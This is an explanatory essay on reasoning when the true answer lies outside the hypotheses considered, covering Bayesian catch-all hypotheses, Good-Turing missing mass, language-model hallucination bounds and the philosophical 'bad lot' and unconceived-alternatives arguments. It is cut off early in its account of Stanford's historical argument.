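# Reasoning when the true answer lies outside every hypothesis a model considers

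## What it means for the truth to be missing from the options

Reasoning under uncertainty usually means spreading probability over a set of possible answers, which statisticians call a hypothesis space, and shifting that probability as evidence comes in. This works well when the set contains the true answer, but when it doesn't, the reasoner can still become nearly certain of a false one. Philosophers of science, statisticians and economists have all studied this problem. It also affects language models, since people constantly give them lists to choose from and questions that take something for granted.

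### Bayes' rule with a cause left out

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a fever and an unusual rash and can think of two causes, a drug reaction and a viral infection. Before examining the rash, the doctor considers them equally likely. A drug reaction produces this rash in 1 patient in 100, and the viral infection produces it in 1 in 1,000.

Each candidate cause is a hypothesis. The probability of 0.5 that each has at the start is its prior. The figures 0.01 and 0.001 are likelihoods: the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed evidence if that hypothesis is true. The probability of a hypothesis once the evidence is in is its posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

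P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / Σ P(e | h′) × P(h′)

The denominator sums over every hypothesis in the set. For the drug reaction, the result is (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.5), or 0.005 / 0.0055, which is about 91%.

Suppose the patient has a tick-borne infection, which produces the rash in half of all cases. The doctor never thought of it, so it has no term in the sum. Had the doctor given it a prior of 10%, and the other two causes 45% each, the rash would have raised the probability of a tick-borne infection to 91% and lowered that of a drug reaction to 8%.

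With equal priors, the original 91% depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods. Likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.09 give 91%, and so do one in a million and one in ten million. The denominator carries some information about how well the whole list fits (0.0055 in the doctor's case, 0.495 with the larger likelihoods), but dividing by it removes that information from the answer. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, calls this a "law of conservation of belief" because the learner has a fixed mass of belief, and data only move it among the hypotheses. The formula is undefined only if every likelihood is exactly zero, because it then divides zero by zero.

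A small denominator does not prove that the true hypothesis is missing either. Any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the data can be improbable even when the model includes the true hypothesis.

### Relative and absolute support

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines possibilities as mutually exclusive if no two can hold together, and jointly exhaustive if at least one must hold. The set of hypotheses must be exhaustive for a posterior to be the plain probability that a hypothesis is true, and the doctor's set was not exhaustive.

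For sets like the doctor's, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* defines the posterior as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence and given that one of the listed hypotheses is true. The entry also shows that the probability without that second condition can be no higher, so the doctor's 91% means "at most 91%". Evidence that pushes a listed hypothesis close to zero therefore counts against it whatever else may be true, but pushing all its listed rivals close to zero does not establish the survivor, because a hypothesis nobody has considered may fit better. In the entry's example, doctors may not have identified every disease that a patient could have.

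Statisticians argued over how much this matters in a discussion published in 1962, which the Error Statistics blog reprints in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring, saying that a posterior only gives the relative probabilities of the hypotheses suggested so far. Egon Pearson said that people start out knowing their probabilities are conditional "and when you come to the answer you forget about it". Barnard added that evidence can justify odds of 2 to 1 on one hypothesis against another without determining the first hypothesis's odds against "the rest of the universe".

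Barnard distinguished relative support, which is how much better the evidence fits one listed hypothesis than another, from absolute support, which is how far the evidence favours a hypothesis when every possibility is considered, listed or not. Lindley was right about the mathematics. But Barnard's objection applies when a doctor treats the patient for a drug reaction, because the doctor is then acting on the diagnosis without the condition that the true cause is on the list.

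It is easy to make a list of hypotheses formally exhaustive, since "it is a drug reaction" and "it is not" cover everything. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains why that gains little. One hypothesis might be that the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion, and the other that it does not. Under some versions of the second hypothesis, nearby stars would appear to shift over the year, and under others they would not, so it gives no definite likelihood for an observation of the stars. Philosophers call a hypothesis that covers everything the others leave out the catch-all hypothesis.

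### Being unsure, not knowing, and lacking an option

Incomplete options are easy to confuse with two more ordinary problems. In the first, a doctor may be unsure which of two listed causes explains a rash because both fit it equally well, and a test that distinguishes them would help. In the second, the right answer may be on the list but the reasoner doesn't know it, like a student who never learned a country's capital and can solve the problem by looking it up.

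Neither remedy works if the cause is not on the list, and high confidence is no sign that the list is complete. If a second, independent symptom also favours the drug reaction over the viral infection by ten to one, the doctor's confidence in the drug reaction rises from 91% to 99%, even though the patient has a tick-borne infection.

Aronowitz gives an example in *The Problem of New Theories*. Someone thinks it about 50% likely that a roommate went shopping, then finds pears in the fridge and moves to about 80% by discarding the possibilities in which there are no pears and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. But the pears have leaves and no stickers, so the person wonders for the first time whether Nina, a friend who grows pears, has visited. Discarding and rescaling could not have produced this hypothesis, because it was not among the possibilities the person was already considering.

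Economists use the term unawareness for the state of a person who has not yet thought of a possibility. Schipper (2014) defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. It also differs from giving the possibility zero probability. A person who is certain that Nina did not visit will value a bet that she stayed away. In Schipper's behavioural test, a person who is unaware that she might have visited makes the same choices whatever the stakes on either outcome.

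Language models often misjudge why they are uncertain. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty (2025)*, the models tended to treat a query as ambiguous and seldom reported that they lacked the ability to answer it. This matters because a clarifying question, a search and a wider list of hypotheses fix different problems.

### Four forms of the problem

The truth can be missing in several ways, and the right response differs.

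| Form | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| A list without the right answer | A quiz asks for Australia's capital and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane | Reject the list and, if possible, supply the answer (Canberra) |
| A question with a false premise | A question asks for the melting point of a substance that never melts | Correct the premise instead of giving a figure |
| A case of an unknown category | A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs receives a fox | Flag the case as belonging to no known category, and keep the categories for other cases |
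| A family of models that omits the real mechanism | An analyst fits straight lines to separate points inside a circle from points outside it | Change or widen the family, and treat the best fit so far as an approximation |

In the 1962 discussion, the statistician Leonard Savage connected false premises to missing options. The question "What is the melting point of californium?" is in effect a list of every possible temperature, presented as exhaustive. But californium might pass straight from solid to gas, or soften gradually like glass, and so have no melting point. Bayes' rule would still turn thermometer readings into a posterior over melting points, but that posterior would be conditional on a melting point existing.

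Statisticians call it misspecification when the truth is missing from a model's hypothesis space. *Why Language Models Hallucinate (2025)* uses straight lines to show that this can happen even when the space is infinite. There are infinitely many lines, but if the truth is a circle, none of them matches it. The paper also discusses trigram models, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. If two sentences differ only before those two words but need different endings, a trigram model has to treat them alike and will be wrong at least half the time.

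An incomplete hypothesis space does not always produce a wrong answer. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo (2026)*, a program learned the words of an invented language from scenes containing shapes. Its hypothesis space could not express the meanings of two words. One applied only if the scene held more objects than the scene before. The other applied to a triangle with an odd count or a circle with an even count. The program left both words unresolved in all 30 runs and never assigned either a wrong meaning. It could leave a word undefined, an option the doctor's calculation lacked.

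All four responses have a drawback when the options include the true answer. For example, someone who rejects every list of options avoids being misled by a bad one, but also rejects lists that contain the truth.

### Where a language model's options come from

Often the user lists the options in the prompt and the model picks one. One common way to score such questions is to take the listed answer to which the model gives the highest probability. Suppose the four listed answers get 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, and all other text gets the remaining 0.96. Rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one discards the 0.96 and gives the top answer 50%.

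That 0.96 may not mean that the right answer is missing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) shows why. In one of its examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". "Whirlpool bath" is right, but a model readily gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed. Different wordings compete for the same probability, so the listed answers can have a low total even when one of them is correct, and rejecting the list because of that total would be a mistake.

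A model can also write its own list of hypotheses. Asked what could cause a rash, it names several diseases and then weighs only those. People have the same difficulty. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) reviews studies in which people came close to Bayes' rule when the experimenter supplied the hypotheses, but made systematic errors when they had to think of them. The paper's historical example is Johannes Kepler, who tried circles and several other shapes for the planets' orbits before he thought of the ellipse.

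Lists that models write are often incomplete too, as *HypoSpace (2025)* found for sets of possible explanations and *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models (2026)* found for open-ended requests such as a story about a well-known chemist. A missing hypothesis can also be partly due to the setup. When *Intercepting the Kangaroo* had the same model, Sonnet, propose meanings for the "more objects than before" word, success went from 30% to 0% to 90% across three versions of the prompt and of the code that read its replies.

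Finally, a model gives probabilities to continuations of a text. After "The cause of the rash is", it assigns a probability to every possible next word and, by multiplying these, to every complete phrase. The phrases cover far more than any written list, but that does not make them a complete hypothesis space.

### Why a nonzero probability is not consideration

The temptation has a mathematical basis. A language model computes a score z for each word in its vocabulary and usually turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

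p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

A language model computes each word's probability with an exponential, which is always positive, so every word gets some probability, as *Sparse Text Generation (2020)* points out. Every string of words therefore does too. "Tick-borne infection" has a probability above zero whatever the prompt, so a nonzero probability doesn't show that the model has considered a tick-borne infection.

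Part of that probability can be a by-product of training. When a word occurs, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it is safer for a model to give every word a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the result as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. If the uniform part had a weight of 0.2 and the vocabulary held 50,000 words, each word would get about 0.000004 from it, whether or not any evidence supported that word. Many systems then cut off the unlikely words before choosing one, which sets their probability to zero at that step.

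Different phrases can also express the same hypothesis, so the probability of a phrase is not the probability of what it means. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives an example in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" describe the same state of a patient. One prompt gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15, and an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase changes, but the total for "urgent" stays at 0.60. That total is still not a posterior, and in the example calibration against known cases changes it to 0.51. Dixon also keeps a separate 0.05 for responses that match none of the expected phrases. Because this 0.05 is probability on unmatched wording, it should not be read as a 5% chance of an unlisted disease.

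*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that imitates text may favour heads more strongly than that, because writers do, and a model that gives the best single prediction should answer heads every time. Neither gives the 60% a user may want. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state its probabilities in words or figures. This addresses the confusion between how often writers mention an event and how often it happens, but the stated probabilities still cover only the events that someone has listed.

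Perfors distinguishes a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it could represent, from its explicit space, which contains what it is actually evaluating. Perfors compares the latent space to all the documents an English typewriter could produce, including *The Tempest*. The explicit space is like the pages typed so far, which are the only ones that can be read, compared or corrected.

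A model might still weigh a diagnosis in its internal computation without writing it down. One sign would be that the probability of "tick-borne infection" rises when the prompt mentions a recent tick bite and falls when that detail is removed. The uniform share in Hewitt and colleagues' mixture would not change with the prompt this way. Usually, though, a diagnosis missing from a language model's answer is more like Kepler's ellipse than the two words that the program in *Intercepting the Kangaroo* could not represent. A language model can write almost any sentence, so its latent space is enormous. It could have named the disease, but no step of its reasoning compared that disease with the rash.

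## The catch-all hypothesis and the probability it should get

Someone who suspects that a list of hypotheses is incomplete can add the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, credits the philosopher Abner Shimony with bringing it into Bayesian reasoning in 1970. With the catch-all on the list, the probabilities no longer depend on assuming that one of the original hypotheses is true.

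Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, treat a hypothesis as a probability distribution over the possible evidence, or as a set of such distributions. They define the catch-all as the set of all distributions that no stated hypothesis includes. In their example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of carrying salmonella if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The catch-all contains the distributions for every other percentage, and also those in which one infected dish makes the next more likely to be infected.

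A calculation without a catch-all in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. In 1962, Dennis Lindley called the problem of unlisted hypotheses a red herring. He later argued that people should assign a probability of zero only to logical falsehoods and one only to logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, and Wenmackers and Romeijn see the catch-all as a way to follow it.

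### The doctor's calculation with a catch-all

Suppose the doctor with the feverish patient gives the drug reaction and the viral infection a prior of 0.45 each and keeps 0.1 for the catch-all. The likelihoods of the stated causes are still 0.01 and 0.001. The doctor also needs a likelihood for the catch-all, which is the probability of this rash if the cause is something else.

Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.0045 for the drug reaction and 0.00045 for the viral infection. If the catch-all's likelihood is 0.05, its product is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The three products sum to 0.00995, so the catch-all's posterior probability is 0.005 / 0.00995, or about 50%. If its likelihood is 0.0001, its product is 0.00001, the sum is 0.00496, and its posterior probability is about 0.2%.

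| Likelihood of the catch-all | Drug reaction | Viral infection | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.0055 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1% | 91% |

In every row, the drug reaction is ten times as probable as the viral infection, but its own probability depends heavily on the catch-all's likelihood. A doctor who knows only that this likelihood is between 0 and 1 can conclude only that the probability of a drug reaction is between 4% and 91%.

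Adding a catch-all takes into account how well the whole list fits the evidence, which the two-cause calculation discarded. With a likelihood of 0.05, the catch-all ends with a posterior probability of about 1% if the stated causes have likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.09, and above 99.9% if they have likelihoods of one in a million and one in ten million. A poor fit by every stated cause therefore counts in favour of an unstated one. But the calculation can only register a poor fit by comparison with the catch-all's likelihood, which is hard to determine.

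### An average over causes nobody has stated

The catch-all's likelihood is an average over all the hypotheses inside it, each weighted by its share of the catch-all's probability:

P(e | catch-all) = Σ P(e | h) × P(h | catch-all)

Suppose that tick-borne infection is the only unlisted cause of the rash, and that it produces the rash in half of its cases. The probability of the rash given the catch-all is then 0.05 if tick-borne infections make up 10% of the catch-all, and 0.0001 if they make up 1 part in 5,000. To choose between these figures, the doctor has to know how common tick-borne infections are among the unlisted causes, but a doctor who had thought to ask that would already have listed them.

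Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science whom Romanovskiy quotes, wrote in 1990 about the "utter intractability" of finding how likely the evidence is if the catch-all is true. Salmon did not consider the catch-all a real hypothesis, since it includes every hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet. Some of those would make the evidence certain and others would make it impossible, and no one can weigh them without knowing what they are.

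There are exceptions. Romanovskiy takes one from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush, in which the stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the catch-all is that she is not. The likelihood of a positive test under the catch-all is the test's false-positive rate. A manufacturer can measure that rate by giving the test to many women who aren't pregnant and counting the positives, without listing the ways of not being pregnant. The doctor might do something similar with a hospital's records, by counting how often this rash appeared in feverish patients who turned out to have neither a drug reaction nor a viral infection. This would measure the average directly, so the doctor wouldn't need to know what went into it.

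Physics has no such records. Romanovskiy's contrasting example is the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, and the observation at the Large Hadron Collider of a particle called the Bs meson decaying into two muons. No one can count how often such decays occur across a population of worlds where the Standard Model is false.

Romanovskiy also discusses giving the catch-all the average of the stated hypotheses' likelihoods, a shortcut that the philosopher Michael Strevens raised and quickly dismissed. Romanovskiy objects that a new theory can differ drastically from its predecessors. Special relativity made it certain that light has the same speed for all observers in uniform motion, while the average over earlier theories was lower. The doctor's table shows another defect. The average of 0.01 and 0.001 is 0.0055, and in that row the catch-all ends at 10%, where it started.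 When the stated causes have equal priors, the shortcut always leaves the catch-all's probability unchanged, so it cannot rise even when those causes fit the evidence badly.

### How large a prior to give it

Choosing a prior for the catch-all is also difficult. A statistician in the 1962 discussion with Barnard thought a "something else" hypothesis would be quite workable for anyone who honestly believed it was rather improbable. That helps when the belief is well founded, but a small prior does not make the catch-all safe to ignore. If the doctor gives it a prior of only 1%, and it consists entirely of tick-borne infection, the rash still raises its probability to about 48%.

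The catch-all's prior can also be too large. In *Vindication*, Shimony restates a principle that he called the tempering condition and traced to the physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys. Under this principle, any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of an investigation. The stated hypotheses have no such chance if the catch-all takes almost all the probability. Similarly, Shimony argues that experimenters should look for sources of bias, but can never learn anything if they let the mere possibility of some unspecified bias undermine every check.

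These principles exclude the extreme probabilities but leave a wide range between them. Scientists often judge a new theory's initial plausibility by its simplicity, its scope and its consistency with other knowledge. Romanovskiy argues that they cannot judge the catch-all this way, because they don't know how many theories it contains or what any of them asserts. Patrick Maher, another philosopher, suggested that people can still have opinions about unformulated theories, and might prefer to bet against the next one to appear. Romanovskiy doubts that anyone has a settled opinion about the seventh theory from now, and assigning a probability to the whole catch-all would require an opinion on every theory in it. A person can also refuse all such bets.

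Giving the catch-all any fixed probability creates a further difficulty, which John Earman described in 1992. He pictured the catch-all as a well of probability from which each new theory draws its prior. If the well starts at 0.1 and every new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 1 in 10,000, only because nine others came before it. Earman also objected that drawing from the well leaves the older theories' probabilities unchanged, whereas a theory like special relativity took support away from its rivals.

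### Comparing only the stated theories

Salmon's solution was to stop asking for the probability of a single theory and ask only how two theories compare. Bayes' rule has the same denominator for both, so dividing one posterior by the other cancels it, and the catch-all goes with it:

P(T₁ | e) / P(T₂ | e) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(e | T₁) / P(e | T₂)]

For the doctor, this is the factor of ten in every row of the table. It requires no guess about unlisted causes, and it is enough for a scientist deciding which of two theories to develop.

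But a ratio measures only relative support. It is the same whether the drug reaction has a probability of 91% or 8%, and it cannot show that both theories are bad. Wenmackers and Romeijn cite the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked in 1906 whether light had to be either a stream of particles or a wave, or could be something else. Evidence that favours waves over particles by a thousand to one does not bear on that question.

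### Leaving the catch-all's values open

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose "open-minded Bayesianism," which gives the catch-all an unspecified prior above zero. They develop a "vocal" and a "silent" version.

The vocal version writes the unknown values as symbols and carries them through the calculation. With τ for the catch-all's prior and x for its likelihood, the doctor's formula becomes:

P(drug reaction | rash) = 0.005(1 − τ) / [0.0055(1 − τ) + τx]

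Setting τ to 0.1 and x to 0.05 gives the 45% in the table, but the vocal reasoner declines to set them. The formula shows how the answer depends on what the doctor doesn't know. But every posterior then contains unknowns, so the reasoner can calculate little beyond the ratios between stated hypotheses. It is also hard to express how much a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis, because the prior and the posterior contain different unknown factors.

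The silent version leaves the catch-all out of the formulas and makes every probability conditional on the truth lying among the stated hypotheses. This is Lindley's 1962 position with the condition written down. Its weakness is that when someone thinks of a new hypothesis, the reasoner can give it almost any posterior probability, because nothing requires the reasoner to work out what the earlier evidence implies about it.

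Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend staying silent most of the time and becoming vocal when a new hypothesis arrives. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes, and all five test positive. This result has a probability of 1 in 10 billion if the kitchen takes precautions and about 1 in 3,000 if it doesn't. If the two hypotheses started out equally probable, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But five positives would be surprising even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector begins to wonder whether the test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. The inspector takes this hypothesis out of the catch-all, gives it a prior as if it had been there from the start, and updates it on the five results. With equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen. The careless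 kitchen's probability falls from nearly 100% among the original two hypotheses to about 0.03% among all three.

This procedure avoids Earman's shrinking, since a catch-all without a stated probability cannot visibly run out. It also lets a new hypothesis lower the standing of the old ones. But Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that all the resulting beliefs are conditional, and an inspector who must decide whether to close the restaurant needs more than a conditional belief. Their model also doesn't specify when to start looking for a new hypothesis. Romanovskiy considers their model the best available way to include a catch-all but rejects the philosopher Chloé de Canson's claim that a rational person must always include one.

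### Estimating the catch-all from a track record

To estimate the catch-all's probability, a reasoner can look at how often earlier lists of hypotheses turned out to be incomplete. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that if this record suggests a field has probably missed at least one theory as plausible as its best one, the catch-all should get about as much probability as the best theory. Suppose each has 0.3 and the known rivals share the other 0.4. Even if experiments eliminate every rival, the best theory and the catch-all both rise to 0.5. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* adds that the catch-all is unlikely to fall from there, because it is hard to see how anyone could get evidence against a theory that nobody has formulated.

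Romanovskiy accepts that the history of science can justify a high prior for the catch-all for fundamental theories, but doubts that it helps with narrower questions. For example, syphilis may have existed in Europe before the first recorded outbreak in the fifteenth century, come from the Americas, or evolved in Europe from an American ancestor. The history of fundamental physics is a poor guide to whether that list of hypotheses is complete.

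When the same kind of case recurs often, statisticians can be more precise by estimating the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. Alan Turing devised an estimate that his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of outcomes that have appeared exactly once divided by the sample size.

Suppose a garage has 200 reports on cars that would not start. The mechanics found the cause each time, and 12 of the causes appear in only one report. The Good-Turing estimate divides 12 by 200, which gives about a 6% chance that the next car has a cause the garage has never seen.

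The Good-Turing estimate works because any of the 200 reports can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 199. The 12 reports with a one-time cause would each have a cause not found in the rest, so 6% of the garage's own reports would have surprised someone who had read all the others. If a cause has probability p, the chance that it is absent from n reports and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Its expected contribution to the Good-Turing estimate is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. These differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for the rare causes that supply nearly all of the missing mass.

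The same records can supply the missing likelihood. Suppose 40 of the 200 reports mention a burning smell, including 6 of the 12 with a one-time cause. The likelihood of the smell under "a cause we have never seen" is then about 6 / 12, and the probability that the next car with a burning smell has a new cause is about 6 / 40, or 15%. The mechanics have updated the catch-all without naming any cause in it, although figures based on 6 reports are rough.

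The estimate depends on three conditions that a garage can roughly meet. The next car has to come from the same population as the last 200. The mechanics have to sort causes consistently, because splitting "flat battery" into ten finer causes would create more one-time entries and raise the estimate. Most importantly, they have to diagnose each car correctly. A garage that writes "flat battery" whenever it is baffled will have few one-time causes and a low estimate of the missing mass. The doctor who never thought of tick-borne infection could produce the same kind of record by filing every case as a drug reaction.

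Scientific theories meet these conditions poorly. A field does not draw its theories repeatedly from a fixed population, and nobody checks each one against a known right answer. If a historian counted five successive theories of gravity, each would appear once, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 5 / 5, or 100%, whether or not the fifth theory was true.

### What missing mass implies about language-model errors

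*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies missing mass to language models, treating the training text as the sample. It covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model can learn it only from the training text. The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. By Turing's reasoning, it approximates how often the model will be given a question that its training text doesn't answer. If the rate is 20%, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

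The exact theorem subtracts several corrections. With probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and N is the number of training examples. δ measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability that the model and the training text each give to the set of answers whose probability under the model is above a certain threshold. With a singleton rate of 20%, a hundred million examples and a δ of zero, the error rate is at least about 18%. With a million examples, this lower bound drops to about 8%. The paper also describes a calibrated procedure whose error rate is no higher than the singleton rate plus a small correction, so the bound is nearly exact for large samples.

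A program can avoid errors despite the bound if it looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". But such a program predicts text poorly, and base models are trained to predict text. Later training could teach a model to reply "I don't know", though the paper argues that most tests reward guessing.

A birthday question also differs from the doctor's problem because the model can consider all 365 possible dates, including the right one, but doesn't know which is right. The missing mass here measures how often the training text leaves a question unanswered, not how often the truth lies outside every answer the model could give.

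Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, look for the simplest property that leads to such errors. They identify innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements that were not in its training data. In their framework all the training data are true, so a model that produces a falsehood must have innovated. They prove that the converse nearly holds. Suppose there are at most K true statements, and U statements that are not in the training data. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − K/U, a model that innovates at all also gives some probability to falsehoods. With a thousand truths and a million unseen statements, that bound is 99.9%. With the same numbers, a model that puts 10% of its probability on unseen statements puts at least 9.8% on falsehoods, with 95% confidence.

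An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2024) tied the error rate directly to the missing mass, but without an extra assumption its guarantee weakened as the training data grew. Das and Srivastava remove that weakness, showing that more data alone cannot eliminate the errors of a model that keeps innovating. But their bound in terms of missing mass is smaller by a factor of K + 1, where K is the number of truths. With a thousand truths and a missing mass of 6%, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 0.006%.

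Both results depend on the assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is plausible for birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum it has never seen. Das and Srivastava tested how closely errors still track new text when their assumptions fail. They trained small models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 short customer reviews. Human and AI judges then decided whether each new text could be a review. The share of text judged not to be a plausible review closely followed the share that was new. But sounding like a review is only a rough measure of truth, and these models are far weaker than current ones. Das and Srivastava do not settle whether the pattern holds for modern language models, and suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce errors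 without stopping innovation.

### How much people leave for "all other problems"

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how much probability people give to a catch-all. They showed some participants a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other participants saw a version without three of the named branches, so "all other problems" had to cover those causes too. Participants estimated the share of failures that belonged to each branch they saw.

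| Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | |
| Starting system, ignition system, vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 23% | 61% |

The last column shows the total probability the first group gave to the removed branches and "all other problems". People who saw a shortened diagram put only a small part of that probability into the catch-all and spread most of it over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

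Someone who deleted the missing branches and rescaled the rest to 100% would give "all other problems" 13% in the first shortened version and 17% in the second. The participants' answers of 14% and 23% are much closer to these figures than to 47% and 61%. They answered almost as if the diagram were complete, even though it included a line for omitted problems.

Some of the gap may come from how people read the diagram. A participant who saw no branch for the starting system might have remembered that a starter motor can fail but counted it under the battery. That could explain why a neighbouring branch grew, but it is a less natural explanation for vandalism, which has no obvious neighbour among the parts of a car.

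## The argument from unconceived alternatives

The participants in the car study had all heard of batteries and ignition systems, and could have remembered them with a little effort. Scientists can face a harder problem, in which nobody has yet thought of the missing explanation. Philosophers call such an explanation an unconceived alternative if it fits the evidence well. They disagree about how common unconceived alternatives are and how strongly anyone should believe the best current theories.

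### The best of a bad lot

Much scientific reasoning seems to be inference to the best explanation. Scientists think of several explanations for some evidence, rank them by how well they explain it, and conclude that the top one is probably true. In 1989, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the top one may be only the best of a bad lot. *Bad Lots, Good Explanations* restates the objection with two sets: all the hypotheses that entail the evidence, and the smaller set of those that people have proposed. Ranking first in the smaller set is a reason to believe a hypothesis only if there are grounds for thinking that this set contains the truth.

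Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, separates the objection into two premises. The first is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of. The second is that they have no reason to think their way of generating theories is likely to produce a true one. Lipton compares believing the top-ranked theory under these conditions to expecting Jones to win the Olympics, knowing only that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain.

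The objection is powerful because it holds even if we rank the available hypotheses perfectly. Such a ranking would give only relative support, and people often need more than that. Lipton's example is a drug with serious side effects. Before giving it to a patient, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug.

### Whether good judges need true theories

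Lipton thinks the two premises contradict each other. Scientists always judge new theories with the help of theories they already accept, which affect how they understand their instruments, describe their data and assess a new idea's plausibility before anyone tests it. If most of these background theories were far from the truth, they would distort the ranking, so scientists can rank reliably only if their background theories are mostly true or close to it. But each background theory won an earlier ranking. If the winners are mostly true, the truth must usually have been among the candidates, so scientists have some ability to think of true theories.

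Lipton imagines two isolated scientific communities that have been equally good at ranking theories. One was lucky enough to think of true theories, while the other thought only of badly mistaken ones. When they use those theories to judge new ones, the unlucky community will do worse, however careful its members are.

The philosopher K. Brad Wray defends the sceptical argument in *The Argument from Underconsideration as Grounds for Anti‐realism* (2008) and argues that the contradiction disappears once the sceptic's position is understood correctly. A sceptic could also say that background theories need to be right only about what people can observe. Lipton suspects that this is not enough for reliable ranking, but does not try to prove it.

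Lipton's second reply is that a scientist can compare a theory with its own negation. One of the two must be true, so a reliable ranking of the pair would show whether the theory is more likely true than false. However, the negation is a catch-all, with the same unknown likelihood that made the doctor's calculation so uncertain. Lipton points out that scientists do compare claims like "this particle exists" and "it does not". They can do that well when they know how often their instruments give false positives, as with the pregnancy test, but they can't do it well for every theory.

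Even if Lipton is right about science as a whole, any particular list of hypotheses may still omit the true answer. Lipton accepts that scientists sometimes fail to think of an answer that is even approximately correct. The doctor with the feverish patient knows a great deal of medicine and correctly ranks a drug reaction above a viral infection, but the doctor's list still omits the tick-borne infection.

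### Repairing the inference

Another response, from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, is that the objection has no special relevance to inference to the best explanation, because if it were a serious problem it would affect every form of inference. In his view, the objection amounts to faulting a form of inference for failing to do something it was never meant to do. Similarly, a valid deductive argument can have a false conclusion if it has a false premise, but this is not a defect in deduction.

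Finnur Dellsén disagrees in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, arguing that the most influential attempts to dismiss the objection as fallacious, incoherent or misguided fail, and that defenders of the inference should revise it instead. The doctor's case supports Dellsén on the practical point, because the doctor is about to treat the wrong disease whether the fault lies in the inference or in the list.

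Lipton suggests one revision, which is to infer the best explanation only if it is good enough. This would sometimes help, since a doctor who notices that drug reactions rarely produce the rash might hesitate to diagnose one. But even when a hypothesis fits the evidence very well, an unlisted one can fit it equally well, and a minimum standard would not rule that out.

Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, proposes a stricter rule. Before inferring anything, a person needs justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations. Under this rule, inference comes fairly late in an inquiry, and Davey claims that bad lots no longer arise. The rule would stop a doctor from diagnosing a rash before consulting a list of diseases that cause rashes. It is less clear how the rule would help with a theory that takes decades to think of, since such a theory may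 not count as easily available.

### Stanford's argument from history

Van Fraassen's objection shows that a lot might be bad, but gives no evidence that any actual lot is. The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for that evidence in the history of science, in the 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Stanford also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, which summarizes the argument. It has four steps:

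1. Scientists reach many fundamental theories by eliminative inference. They rule out the rivals they can think of and accept the theory that remains.
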